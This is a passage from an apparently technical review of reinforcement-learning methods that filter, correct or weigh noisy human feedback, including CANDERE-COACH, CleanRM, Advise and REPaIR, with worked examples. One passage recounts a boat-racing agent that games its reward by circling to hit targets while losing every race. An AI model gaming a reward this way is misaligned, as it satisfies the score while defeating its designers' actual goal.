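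Finally, the actions in both tasks have a natural order and no lasting consequences. The dog's choice does not affect where the next rat appears, and one light level does not limit the next. The experiments therefore do not show how ABLUF would do in a game like Pac-Man, where a move can be good solely because of what it makes possible later.

### Later uses of ABLUF

No other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments, and no later paper appears to use ABLUF as a baseline, although a search by name could miss one. He and colleagues released their code, so a replication could build on it.

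Xu He's doctoral thesis, *Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning Methods* (He, 2021), describes the same experiments without adding new ones, and prints the same formula for UCB. It suggests a new use for feedback models, interpreting ratings in online shops, but does not test it. A low rating from a customer who likes almost everything is a more serious criticism than the same rating from one who is always harsh, and a feedback model could learn the difference.

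Other researchers have mostly taken different approaches. Scherf and colleagues mention an expectation-maximization method for uncertain input, probably ABLUF, in their review of earlier work. However, they compare their own program with one that relies less on human advice over time. Four years after ABLUF appeared, *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) still described learning from noisy positive and negative feedback as "an important unmet need".

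## Filtering out wrong feedback when training neural networks

Advise, I-SABL and ABLUF all record the feedback for each action in each state. This works when a task involves only four edges of a square or ten light levels, because the trainer comments on the same action several times and correct signals can outnumber mistakes. In a task with millions of possible states, the agent rarely visits the same state twice, so almost every count is 0 or 1 and a wrong signal usually has no correct ones to outnumber it.

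### From tables to predictions

Cart Pole, a standard test task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, has this problem. Its state consists of four continuous numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and tipping speed. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, met a similar difficulty in a copy of Minecraft, where the agent sees only images. They point out that Griffith and colleagues' approach relies on matching each state exactly, which is difficult when images vary slightly. The program by He and colleagues also has to score every action in every state, so it cannot run when states are continuous.

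Instead of storing feedback in a table, a neural network learns from examples to predict the feedback for a state and an action, including states it has never seen. Labels from similar states can therefore substitute for repeated labels of the same state. But the network also makes predictions for states unlike any in its training data, and these may be wrong. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by training several copies of the network's final layers on different random samples of the feedback. The agent earned a bonus for taking the action the network predicted to be best, but only if the copies largely agreed. In the Atari game Bowling, it averaged about 180 points, compared with 150 for a human expert.

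This check catches predictions that rest on too little feedback, but it misses a trainer's repeated mistake, because all the copies learn it and make the same wrong prediction. Other programs check the trainer's labels directly. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020) describes a robot system that reads approval or disapproval from brain signals. When as many as 40% of the signals were inconsistent, filtering produced a store of feedback that was 80% correct.

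### Deep COACH on a limited budget

Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH, has no such check. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used it to teach an agent tasks in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. To get more out of each press, the program stores the steps that led up to it and trains on them repeatedly, so it also trains repeatedly on wrong presses.

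*CANDERE-COACH*, by Li, Das and Taylor (2024), measured how wrong feedback affects learning, using a simulated trainer with up to 40% of its labels wrong. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH still learned Cart Pole at the 40% error rate, though slowly, as theory predicts for random errors below one half. When limited to 1,000 labels, it did much worse as the error rate rose, and its performance even declined during training. After those labels are used up, no new ones arrive to outweigh the wrong ones already stored.

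The researchers deliberately set a tight budget of 1,000 labels because Deep COACH could master the task with that many perfect labels but not with 750. Lunar Lander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, showed the same pattern. In Door Key, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the final score at 40% was about 0.4 with unlimited feedback and 0.2 with a limited budget.

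### Sorting labels by surprise

CANDERE-COACH adds a classifier to Deep COACH. The classifier is a second neural network that estimates how likely "good" and "bad" are for a given state and action. The method treats a label as suspect if the classifier found it surprising, and measures surprise by the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the classifier gave to the trainer's actual label)

A label that the classifier thought 95% likely has a loss of 0.05, and one it thought 10% likely has a loss of 2.30. Training goes as follows:

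1. The classifier learns from a small set of labels known to be correct.
2. The agent acts, and the program stores each label with its state and action.
3. The program draws a batch of stored labels, 256 in the published settings, and sorts them by loss.
4. It keeps the share of labels it expects to be correct, starting with the lowest loss. At an error rate of 30%, it keeps 70%.
5. It flips the labels with the highest loss, from "good" to "bad" or the reverse, and leaves out the rest.
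6. It trains both the agent's policy and the classifier on the kept and flipped labels, then returns to step 2.

The published flipping rate is 0.6. The printed algorithm applies this rate to the whole batch, which would flip many of the labels it had just kept. The rate makes more sense as a share of the suspect labels, so the example below uses it that way. In a batch of ten labels at 30% noise, the program keeps seven, flips two (60% of three, rounded) and leaves out one.

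| Trainer's label | Probability the classifier gave it | Loss | Is the label correct? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 0.05 | Yes | Kept |
| Bad | 92% | 0.08 | Yes | Kept |
| Good | 90% | 0.11 | Yes | Kept |
| Bad | 85% | 0.16 | Yes | Kept |
| Good | 80% | 0.22 | Yes | Kept |
| Bad | 70% | 0.36 | Yes | Kept |
| Good | 60% | 0.51 | No | Kept |
| Bad | 45% | 0.80 | Yes | Left out |
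| Good | 20% | 1.61 | No | Flipped to "bad" |
| Bad | 10% | 2.30 | No | Flipped to "good" |

The batch began with seven correct labels out of ten. After filtering, eight of the nine remaining labels are correct, or 89%. One mistake remained because the classifier was unsure about that action, and one correct label was lost for the same reason.

Flipping works because there are only two labels, so the opposite of a wrong one must be right. The method doesn't use the trainer's silence, which has no opposite. The program also keeps seven labels out of ten however many are wrong, but a random batch of ten at this error rate has exactly three mistakes only 27% of the time. This matters less with 256 labels, since the number of mistakes will usually be between 62 and 92.

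### Results with up to 40% wrong labels

Li, Das and Taylor compared the full method with two simpler versions and with Deep COACH, which received the same number of correct labels at the start. The table shows how many clean examples each version needed to beat Deep COACH, or how many it had if it failed to.

| Task and error rate | No flipping, classifier fixed after step 1 | No flipping, classifier retrained | Full method |
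|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 30% | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Cart Pole, 40% | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Door Key, 30% | Failed with 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Door Key, 40% | Failed with 12 | Failed with 12 | 12 |
| Lunar Lander, 30% | Failed with 150 | Failed with 150 | 150 |
| Lunar Lander, 40% | Failed with 150 | Failed with 150 | 150 |

A method can outperform Deep COACH without mastering the task. In Lunar Lander, where a score of 200 counts as success, the full method passed that score at 30% but fell short at 40%. In Cart Pole at 40%, it learned well but its performance was unstable, and in a separate test it needed 40 clean examples to reach the maximum score.

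Retraining the classifier matters because the agent keeps reaching states that the clean examples don't cover. In Cart Pole with 30% wrong feedback, a version that retrained the classifier, didn't flip labels, and started from 25 clean examples had about 95% correct labels after filtering. When the classifier wasn't retrained, that share fell as the agent explored. With 25 examples, it hovered around 70%, no better than without filtering.

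Retraining the classifier can also hurt performance. In Lunar Lander, the version that retrained it but never flipped labels did worse than plain Deep COACH, because the classifier had learned from wrong labels. With unlimited feedback in Cart Pole, performance was very low when the classifier had too few clean examples, although Deep COACH would have learned the task without a filter. When only 20% of labels were wrong, the filter made little difference in Cart Pole and Door Key.

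Providing clean examples demands more of a trainer than giving ordinary feedback, because the trainer has to know the best action in each sampled state. In the experiments, an expert program identified that action, and the researchers labelled it "good" and every other action "bad". In Cart Pole, they also tested the full method with wrong labels in the clean set. It still worked with 10% or 20% of these labels wrong, though less well, and began to fail at 30%.

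The filter works with Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER, as well as with COACH. With the filter, Deep TAMER learned Cart Pole when 30% of the feedback was wrong. At 40%, it scored much lower but still beat the version without the filter.

### What the filter assumes about mistakes

These results all come from simulated trainers whose mistakes matched the method's assumptions. Each label had the same fixed, independent probability of being wrong, and the program was given that probability.

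A wrong estimate of the error rate can make the feedback worse. If a designer assumes 40% of labels are wrong when only 10% are, a batch of 256 has about 26 mistakes, but the program flags 102 labels and flips 61 of them. Even if those flips correct every mistake, they also make 35 correct labels wrong, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 16%. The designer could estimate the rate by having the trainer label the clean examples as well, but with 30 examples and a true rate of 30%, the estimate would typically be off by about 8 percentage points.

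The method also assumes that each action in each state has one correct label. This fits poorly with COACH, where a trainer can be right to call an action "good" when a beginner nearly succeeds and "bad" when the agent repeats it later. The classifier ignores the agent's progress, so it would treat one of these labels as a mistake.

### A near miss that earns mostly praise

The most serious weakness is the assumption that errors are equally likely everywhere. Suppose only point 3 deserves "good". The trainer who praises every catch and scolds every miss will praise the dog on 71% of visits to point 3 and 55% of visits to point 4. A classifier that has learned these rates gives "good" a lower loss than "bad" at point 4, although "bad" is correct.

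The next table shows the results of applying the filter to 100 labels from each point. Of the 200 labels, 84 are wrong, so a program given the error rate keeps 116, flips 50 and leaves out 34.

| Label | Number | Correct? | Loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" at point 3 | 71 | Yes | 0.34 | All kept |
| "Good" at point 4 | 55 | No | 0.60 | 45 kept, 10 left out |
| "Bad" at point 4 | 45 | Yes | 0.80 | 21 flipped, 24 left out |
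| "Bad" at point 3 | 29 | No | 1.24 | All flipped |

After filtering, both points have only praise labels. The share of correct labels has risen from 58% to 60%, but the labels no longer show that point 3 is better. The classifier then trains on these labels and gives point 4 an even higher probability of being right.

Clean examples can prevent this. If the classifier had learned from them that point 4 is wrong, the 84 mistakes would have had the highest losses and the filter would have removed them all. But a dozen or even 150 examples can cover only a small part of a large task, and they don't help with near misses outside that part.

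An easier repair may be to compare losses only between examples that received the same label, as Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) recommend in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. CANDERE-COACH instead sorts all the labels together. In the dog's case, "good" has a lower loss at point 3 than at point 4, and "bad" has a lower loss at point 4 than at point 3, so if each label had its own list, sorted from lowest loss to highest, the correct labels would come first in both. Given the number of mistakes in each list, a program could then separate the correct labels from the wrong ones perfectly.

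Separate lists, like averaging, fail when the trainer praises a worse action more often than the best one. If the trainer praises the worse action 65% of the time and the best action 60% of the time, "good" has a loss of 0.43 for the worse action and 0.51 for the best.

### Evidence on errors that vary

Research on labelled images supports the same conclusion. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) argues that people mislabel difficult cases more often, so a filter that keeps low-loss examples favours easy ones. In an experiment described in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), wrong labels remained among the low-loss examples when the error rate depended on the image. A survey, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), concludes more favourably that such filters generally still work with these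 errors, though they can do considerably worse than with uniform ones.

Li and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning with RIME, a program that filters out some comparisons between two recordings of behaviour and flips others. At a 40% error rate, a simulated running robot scored 309 when the errors were random, but almost zero when they fell on pairs that looked alike and had nearly equal predicted rewards. In this task, RIME was the best of four programs in only 6% of the settings, although the other three had no filter.

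Errors between similar options sometimes did less harm than random ones. With 40% of answers wrong, a simulated walking robot scored 360 when the errors fell on similar recordings but only 120 when they were random. Li and colleagues suggest that confusing two similar recordings does little harm because they usually deserve similar rewards. In Cart Pole, an AI model acting as the trainer gave the wrong answer for 46% of pairs, mostly between similar images, and the agent still learned. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. Whether confusing similar options matters therefore depends on how much reward the agent loses by settling for the worse one.

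In general, no filter can recover the correct labels from noisy ones alone. Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when error rates vary freely between examples, reliable learning requires either clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

### Estimating a separate error rate for each example

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a few clean labels to estimate how error rates vary. Their method trains reward models, which score a language model's answers so that it can learn to give better ones. The program corrects each label m (1 for "good", 0 for "bad") with the formula that Sumyk and Kosovan used for their checker. But α, the rate at which bad answers get a "good" label, and β, the rate at which good answers get a "bad" one, now depend on the answer x:

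(m − α(x)) / (1 − α(x) − β(x))

With separate rates for each action, the formula can change the order of two actions, which it can't do with a single pair. Suppose the trainer praises the rival 65% of the time and the best action 60% of the time, and the program has learned that α = 0.65 and β = 0.1 for the rival, and α = 0.1 and β = 0.4 for the best action. A "good" for the rival then counts as 1.4 and a "bad" as −2.6, which average out to 0. For the best action the values are 1.8 and −0.2, which average out to 1, so the correction ranks it above the rival even though the trainer praised the rival more often.

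A small neural network estimates the rates α and β for each noisy example, and the program uses them to correct the example's label. It then compares the corrected examples with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches the two collections so that the total difference between paired examples is as small as possible. Two examples count as more different if their answers differ in content or their labels disagree. The network adjusts its estimates to reduce the total difference, which moves a noisy example's corrected label towards the clean labels of similar answers.

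The reward model then learns from all the noisy labels, with none left out. For an answer labelled "good", it minimizes

[(1 − α) × loss if the answer is good − β × loss if it is bad] / (1 − α − β)

and the formula for "bad" mirrors this one. Pan and colleagues prove that, if the estimated rates are right, the result equals the loss on clean labels on average. The rates must add up to less than 1 for every answer. Their proof that the program can find the rates also requires clean examples of both good and bad answers close to each noisy one.

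They tested the method on three public collections of rated answers, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model predicted those labels worse than always guessing their average would.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
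|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Co-teaching (keeps low-loss labels) | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| TrainRef (best of 20 competing methods) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Co-teaching, one of the methods that inspired CANDERE-COACH's filter, did only slightly better here than no correction. Unlike CANDERE-COACH, it had no clean examples and did not flip labels, so CANDERE-COACH might have done better. The third row shows that CleanRM's results were worse by 0.06 to 0.24 without separate error rates. Language models trained with CleanRM's scores also improved. Qwen3-8B, for example, had a safety score of 0.79 on a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.67 without correction.

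However, the errors were artificial. Pan and colleagues used another reward model's predictions to set each answer's error rate, so the rates followed a pattern that a network can learn, whereas human errors may be less regular.

### Moving to step-by-step feedback

The correction formula needs only a binary label and two error rates, so it would apply just as well to a state and an action as to a written answer. It would suit the dog's trainer, whose errors depend on where the dog goes, and would remove the need to know one overall error rate in advance.

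The clean labels would be harder to obtain. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated answers, so 5% of its training data is up to 1,850 labels, which is more than the total feedback budget in Cart Pole. Five percent of that budget would be 50 labels, and the program would have to use them to learn two error rates for every region of the task. Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from experts or by asking for the same judgement several times, but asking again would correct only slips, not misjudgements.

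CleanRM matches one fixed collection of answers to another, but a learning agent moves away from the states where the designer collected clean labels as it improves. CleanRM might then treat a difference between old and new states as a difference in the trainer's accuracy. The designer would probably have to collect new clean labels during training. The designer would also have to handle silence and late presses separately, because CleanRM handles only "good" and "bad" labels already attached to the right answer.

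Pan and colleagues did not test CleanRM on an agent that learns from live feedback. Li, Das and Taylor left experiments with human trainers, and with errors that depend on the situation, to future work. The later study by Li and colleagues covered such errors, but only for comparisons between recordings and without human trainers.

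## Detecting a trainer who is consistently wrong

A filter can remove some wrong labels when most of the trainer's labels are right. It can't help with a trainer who firmly believes that the second-best action is the best, because this trainer's feedback looks like that of someone who is right. To find the mistake, a program needs information beyond the feedback.

### Two trainers with the same feedback

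Suppose the dog can go only to point 3 or point 4, and the program receives the button presses but no information about the rats. A mistaken trainer watches an edge where rats favour point 3 but believes they favour point 4, while a correct trainer watches an edge where they do favour point 4. Both sometimes press the wrong button.

| | Best point | Preferred point | "Good" at point 3 | "Good" at point 4 |
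|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken trainer | 3 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| Correct trainer | 4 | 4 | 20% | 80% |

Any record of feedback is equally probable in both cases, so it can't change the odds between them. If the designer assumes beforehand that 95% of trainers know the best point, the probability the program assigns to point 4 being the best can never exceed 95%. Even a million labels can only make it almost certain that the trainer prefers point 4. Advise, I-SABL and ABLUF share this limit because they infer the trainer's preferred action, λ(s), which may not be the best one, however well they model slips and silence.

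A program that expects a single best action could detect some consistent errors. With six points to choose from, a trainer who has mixed up the buttons will scold one point and praise the other five. But a trainer with a mistaken preference will praise one point and scold five, which is the same pattern a correct trainer produces.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They consider an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true one, for instance because a human supervisor misjudges its behaviour. For every true reward function with values from 0 to 1, there is a reversed one in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r, and a corresponding pattern of errors that produces the same observations. The agent therefore behaves identically in both cases, and its true rewards in the two add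 up to 1 per step, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. Without some assumption about the errors, no agent can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible loss.

### Checking a few answers

The environment's reward would distinguish the two trainers, because the dog would catch more rats at point 3 in one case and at point 4 in the other. Other trainers might also reveal the mistake if they don't share it. A third option is to verify a few of the trainer's labels. Everitt and colleagues' positive results all assume some "safe" states, where the designers have made sure that the observed reward is correct.

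A few verified answers are enough to catch a trainer who is wrong everywhere. If a trainer's consistency is either 0.8 or 0.2, each label that contradicts a known answer multiplies the odds of 0.2 by four, and three in a row multiply them by 64. Local mistakes are harder to find. If a trainer is wrong in 5% of states, 20 checks in randomly chosen states will miss all of them 36% of the time. The clean examples used by neural filters can miss local mistakes in the same way.

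### Multiplying two policies

Griffith and colleagues combine feedback with the environment's reward by multiplication. The agent keeps one policy, π_R, based on the reward, and another, π_F, based on the feedback. Each gives the probability that an action is the best. The agent then acts according to

π ∝ π_R × π_F

where ∝ means that the program rescales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose the dog has caught enough rats to be 90% sure that point 3 is better, but the mistaken trainer has been praising point 4. With C = 0.8, Advise's formula gives the following results.

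| | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from reward | 90% | 10% |
| Policy from feedback, if point 4 leads by one label | 20% | 80% |
| Combined policy | 69% | 31% |
| Policy from feedback, if point 4 leads by three labels | 2% | 98% |
| Combined policy | 12% | 88% |

Three labels are enough to outweigh the dog's experience. More experience won't necessarily correct this, because the wrong feedback also accumulates. Each label from this trainer adds an average of 0.83 to the log-odds for point 4. Each visit subtracts only about 0.055, even if the dog knows that one point succeeds 71% of the time and the other 55%, and only has to find out which is which. If a mistaken trainer comments on more than about one visit in 15, the feedback will therefore eventually outweigh the dog's experience.

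Multiplying the probabilities from two independent sources is correct only if both are accurate. Here C should be 0.2, because the trainer's labels disagree with the best action 80% of the time. The policy from reward can also be overconfident. Griffith and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning method assigned near-certain probabilities too early, and they adjusted its exploration by hand to compensate.

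### Estimating each trainer's consistency

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to estimate C during training, separately for each trainer. Their program uses expectation maximization. It first estimates the probability P that an action is the best, from both the reward and the feedback. It then updates the trainer's consistency:

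C = (P × number of "goods" + (1 − P) × number of "bads") / total number of labels

It repeats the two steps until C stops changing.

Suppose the mistaken trainer has praised point 4 eight times and scolded it twice, and has done the reverse at point 3. Based on the dog's experience, point 4 has only a 30% chance of being the best. The program starts at C = 0.5, where feedback has no effect, so P is 0.3 and the new C is (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2) / 10 = 0.38. The feedback now counts slightly against point 4, which lowers P to 0.001 and C to 0.20. From then on, the program treats this trainer's praise as criticism.

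The reward only has to move the chance slightly away from 50% to shift the estimate of C. If it had given point 4 a 70% chance, the same labels would have led to C = 0.80, and at exactly 50% the estimate would have stayed at 0.5. A little early luck with the rats could therefore lead the program to rate a good trainer as a bad one. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over many states, giving more weight to states with more feedback and larger learned values.

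They tested the method in the small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each labelled a fifth of the actions. The estimates of consistency converged to the true values for all eight. The agent learned faster than an agent without feedback and one that used a fixed consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with a single trainer, one with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8 once the program had estimated the trainer's consistency.

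These trainers were equally unreliable in every state. A trainer who is right about most of the game but wrong about one part of it would get a high overall consistency estimate, so the program would trust the wrong labels too. Yamagata and colleagues suggested estimating consistency separately for groups of states, but left this to future work.

### Asking more trainers

When there is no environment reward, a program can compare trainers with each other. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) describes a system that combines "good" and "bad" labels from several people. The system weights each trainer's label by a trust score and chooses the label that is more likely to be right. It then raises the scores of trainers who agreed with that choice and lowers the scores of the others, with larger changes when the choice is clearer. It is more likely to ask again when an earlier choice was uncertain.

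Guo and colleagues tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with five simulated trainers. When the trainers were right 70% of the time on average, the agent learned about 90% of the best solution, but only around 70% with a single trainer. Asking again only where the system was unsure took about a tenth as much feedback as asking after every action, and usually led to a better policy.

The method assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than chance and that their errors are largely independent. If three of five trainers believe that rats favour point 4, the system will accept their answer and give less weight to the two who are right, which makes the next wrong decision more likely. People who see the same misleading evidence are likely to make the same mistake. In the sorting task by Scherf and colleagues, where colours misled the participants, recruiting more people would only have added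 more votes for sorting by colour.

Agreement among teachers can also be a poor guide when the task changes. In *The Consensus Paradox* (Mesto and Cruz, 2026), four expert teachers guided an agent through a grid world with changing goals. The methods with the highest agreement succeeded 32.3% of the time, slightly less often than picking a teacher at random (34.5%). Steady rewards are no more reliable as a sign of quality. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), agents that could choose between teachers preferred those with low but steady rewards to those with much higher but more variable ones.

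### Trust that depends on the state and action

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, estimate trust separately for each action in each state. A trainer who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend, for example, may give bad feedback only near its limits. Their method, REPaIR, compares feedback with the total reward at the end of an episode, meaning one attempt at the task:

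1. For every action in every state, the program remembers the highest total reward of any episode that included it.
2. It rescales these totals from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The result is its trust in praise for that action. Its trust in a scolding is 1 minus this number.
3. It keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest. The designer sets the two thresholds.

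They tested REPaIR in a simulated task where a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. The robot earned 100 points for ending correctly, lost 10 for ending too early or with the wrong contents, and lost 1 for every other action. The simulated trainer was right in a chosen share of states and wrong in the rest. The table compares Griffith and colleagues' method with and without REPaIR at ten fixed values of C.

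| States with correct feedback | REPaIR better | No clear difference | REPaIR worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR is a good choice for a designer who doesn't know how reliable the trainer is. But a robot using REPaIR outperformed one without feedback only when at least 60% of states had correct feedback. With worse trainers, REPaIR mostly limited the damage, whereas Yamagata and colleagues' method turned the trainers' errors into useful information.

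Kessler Faulkner and colleagues found that, with perfect feedback, adding REPaIR to two methods based on TAMER gave worse results than five or six of the ten fixed settings. One likely reason is that a successful episode can include a harmless mistake. In the bin task, the quickest solution earns 94 points, and a robot that puts a fifth object in the first bin, takes it out again and then finishes earns 92. If the lowest recorded total is −106, trust in a scolding for the fifth object is only 0.01, and REPaIR with Griffith and colleagues' method would treat this correct scolding as praise.

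They also tried REPaIR on a real robot learning to grasp a cup, with feedback from a camera system that lost sight of the cup when the arm was in the way. The average score was higher with REPaIR than without it (1,788 against 1,680 at C = 0.8), but with five runs of each method the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

### Consistent mistakes in one state

Scherf and colleagues adapted REPaIR's comparison with total reward to suggestions for the next action. Their program sets its trust in a suggestion to the lowest of its scores for this comparison, the consistency of recent suggestions and, optionally, signs of hesitation.

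In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid of 20 squares to a goal without stepping into a fire. It received correct advice everywhere except in one square. When the advice there was a random wrong direction, the program learned faster than both an agent without advice and one whose trust in the trainer declined over time. When the advice was always "up", the program did no better than the agent with declining trust (p = 0.605), and both learned more slowly than the agent without advice.

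The consistency score cannot detect a trainer who is consistently wrong, because the wrong advice never varies. Total reward can reveal the error only after the agent has found a better course of action, and even then the total is barely lower if the advice causes only a small detour.

Adding signs of hesitation solved the problem when the simulated trainer hesitated over 95% of its wrong advice. When the trainer hesitated over only half of it, the program again learned more slowly than it would have without advice.

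The program's success with the people who sorted by colour is weak evidence that it can detect a consistent false belief. The robot's state recorded an object's weight but not its colour, so a participant who always put blue objects in the blue box would have suggested different boxes for equally heavy objects. The program probably scored this advice as inconsistent, even though the participant followed a strict rule. If the state had included colour, the consistency score would have missed the mistake.

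### Reducing the influence of feedback over time

Deep policy shaping extends Griffith and colleagues' method to tasks with too many states for a table. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, train a neural network to predict the probability y that an action is right. If the trainer presses "good", the network minimizes

−ln[C × y + (1 − C) × (1 − y)]

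and the formula for "bad" swaps C and 1 − C. With C = 0.75, no single label can have a loss above 1.39, so one surprising label has limited influence on the network. The program multiplies the network's probabilities by the policy learned from reward, as Griffith and colleagues do.

It also pulls the network's probabilities gradually towards 0.5, where they have no effect. With the settings in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer version of the paper, the permitted distance from 0.5 halves every 23,000 to 230,000 steps. Trainers lose influence at the same rate whether they are right or wrong, so a trainer who is consistently wrong can delay the agent but can't outweigh the reward forever.

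Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only when it was very close to a target. Averaged over 100 random settings, the agent collected 16% more reward than one without feedback when all labels were correct. It collected 4% more when 75% of labels were correct and 2% less when 60% were, but neither difference was significant. The researchers gave the program the true value of C, so it does not detect unreliable trainers. The errors were also random.

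### Reusing wrong advice

A consistent mistake is more harmful when a program reuses advice. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) presents a program that stores each suggested action with a compact description of the 16 most recent states. When no new advice is available, the program retrieves the best matches, up to five, among stored situations that closely resemble the current one. If their actions are similar enough, it may carry out the most common one or, for continuous actions such as the force on a joint, their average.

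This lets the agent use each suggestion far more often. In Cart Pole, a program that reused advice only in identical states did so 18 times, while the new one reused advice about 28,000 times. With a simulated four-legged robot, the first program never reused advice, and the new one did so at least 119,000 times. The agents learned faster early in training, especially on the more complex tasks.

The program does not check whether the advice is good. Liang and Cruz lowered the advisor's accuracy from 100% to 90% with the four-legged robot and found that the method was still sensitive to errors, as other advice methods are. Reusing advice caused problems even when every suggestion had been right for its original state. In a task similar to Cart Pole but with continuous forces, averaging advice from situations that only roughly matched seems to have reduced the reward later in training. With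 the four-legged robot, a looser standard for similarity helped at first but ultimately kept the agent from settling on a good policy.

Requiring the stored actions to agree protects against occasional slips. If there are two possible actions and each of the five stored suggestions has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than 1%. But if the trainer always gives the wrong advice in a certain kind of situation, all five will agree on the wrong action. The program will then repeat the mistake in similar states that the trainer has never seen.

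A designer could combine this memory with a trust score for each group of similar states. Each time the program reused advice, the result would be evidence about that advice, and a bad result could lower the trust score for all the related suggestions. Liang and Cruz did not test this combination.

### When the reward is sparse, wrong or missing

Checking feedback against reward works best when the reward arrives soon and often. In REPaIR's bin task, the robot earns nothing until it has placed all six objects and ended the task. Before its first success, the highest total comes from ending the task immediately, which loses 10 points. If the trainer correctly scolds the robot for this, REPaIR gives the scolding a trust of 0 and turns it into praise. Once the robot has had a success worth 94 points, and if its lowest total so far is −106, trust in the same scolding rises to 0.52. REPaIR therefore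 reverses correct feedback before the first success, when the robot most needs help.

Other programs have a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues' program relied less on advice that differed from the agent's own choices. This check slightly slowed learning in a maze when the advisor was perfect, because an inexperienced agent's choices often differ from good advice. With less accurate advisors, the check seemed to cancel out the benefit of advice, although a few failed runs may have distorted the averages.

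A badly specified reward is worse, because more experience makes the program more confident in the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. A trainer who scolded it for circling would be right, but would disagree with the score. If this happened often enough, Yamagata and colleagues' method would estimate the trainer's consistency at below 0.5 and reverse all of the trainer's labels, including correct ones about steering. It would also reverse the labels of the trainer who doesn't want the dog to disturb a cat at point 3.

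When a trainer's estimated consistency is low, Yamagata and colleagues recommend that a person investigate, since either the trainer or the reward may be at fault. Until someone has checked, a cautiously designed program could ignore the trainer's feedback instead of reversing it.

The lamp task has no reward to compare the person's feedback with. Other people's answers don't help either, because those people may like a different brightness. The program can only ask the same person again under better conditions, such as after a minute in the chosen light. If the person still prefers that level, the program has no grounds for treating the preference as a mistake.

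## Testing a feedback model before relying on it

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated trainers. An agent can do well with one just because both use the same feedback model. A designer should therefore check the feedback model against real people's button presses, and then test how badly the agent learns when the model is wrong.

A wrong model can do more harm than the trainer's own mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which a program watched people act and inferred what they wanted. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the program's conclusions far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the poorer of two rewards and heads for it. A program that assumes the person is far-sighted but slightly careless concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally.

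### Why researchers simulate trainers

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* that human trainers cost money, take time and differ widely from one another. Experiments with them are also hard to repeat, because people learn the task or tire of it. A researcher can reset a simulated trainer after every run and change one trait at a time.

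Bignold and colleagues created 36 simulated trainers for a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The trainers' accuracy and availability each ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Each trainer taught 100 agents, which would have taken 3,600 training sessions with people. Performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40%, where most of the feedback is wrong. A simulated trainer needs at least part of the solution in advance, though, so this approach suits tasks that someone already knows how to solve.

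Results with simulated trainers only partly carry over to people. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated labels with crowdsourced human labels on three movement tasks. Agents did better with human feedback early in training but with simulated feedback at the end.

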